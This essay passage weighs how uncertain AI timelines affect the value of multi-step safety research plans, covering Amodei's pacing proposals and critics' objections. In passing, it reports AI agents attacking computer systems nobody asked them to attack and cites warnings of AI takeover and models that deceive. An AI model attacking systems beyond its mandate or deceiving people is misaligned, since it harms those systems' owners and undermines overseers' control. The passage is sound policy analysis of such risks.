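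The example assumed that everyone knew the deadline was year 7, but nobody knows when a safety technique will have to be ready. Anthropic thinks its systems could automate research, including AI development, as soon as early 2027. In November 2026, Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, had warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

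Anthropic names an early date for a capability, as fusion companies name the earliest year for a power plant, while Christiano describes a risk over a period. Neither says when the danger will probably arrive. But both timeframes are much shorter than the ten years that some interpretability researchers would like, so a planner should give substantial weight to a deadline only a few years away.

An early deadline hurts a plan most if only its last step has value.

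| Deadline | Only the end has value | Third step is worth 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 3 | 21 |
| Year 7 | 24 | 35 |
| Year 10 | 33 | 40 |

Moving the deadline from year 7 to year 5 removes almost all the value of the plan that needs the last step, but only about 40% of the other plan's value. A planner who thinks both deadlines are equally likely should value the plan that needs the last step at about 13 points and the other at about 28. Extra time has diminishing returns. The two years after year 5 add 21 points to the plan that needs the last step, while the three years after year 7 add only 9.

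Governments and companies can partly choose the deadline. In April 2025 Amodei wrote of AI progress, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he argued that developers must slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment.

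He also explained that he had not thought so earlier because models in 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. Researchers have plenty to study in today's models. This affects the calculation because moving the deadline from year 5 to year 7 helps only if safety researchers can keep working at full speed. If they depend on stronger AI systems for their research, a slowdown delays some of their work too.

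In November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the whole field. The outline includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Even at 90 days each, gaining a year would take four waits. Amodei still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because he fears authoritarian states would get ahead and thinks developers can build AI safely. Anthropic has promised to publish a proposal on pacing by January 15, 2027, or explain why not.

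The proposals' opponents have very different aims. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thinks safety is up to developers, and told CBS News in September that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". According to Axios, he called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let the companies shape rules in their own favour. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same suspicion, that the leading companies may want to keep new competitors out. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

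Other critics want regulation but don't trust the people proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when led by the company currently winning. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down".

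These objections concern who should set the pace and whether a law will pass. They do little to show that extra time would be useless, although Sacks's view that the fears are overblown does challenge the need for it. The disagreement mainly gives planners a reason not to assume a slowdown. A plan that works only if Congress passes a law to slow AI development has the same weakness as the 1976 fusion plan, which worked only if Congress kept funding it.

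A developer can also commit to not building or releasing a more capable model until a particular technique passes a particular test. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade it. A commitment with a published test would be much stronger. If the last step arrived late, the developer would lose time and money, and rivals might overtake it, but it would not be running a model it couldn't check. Without such a commitment or a good fallback, depending on the last step of the five-step plan means accepting a 76% chance that the deadline comes first.
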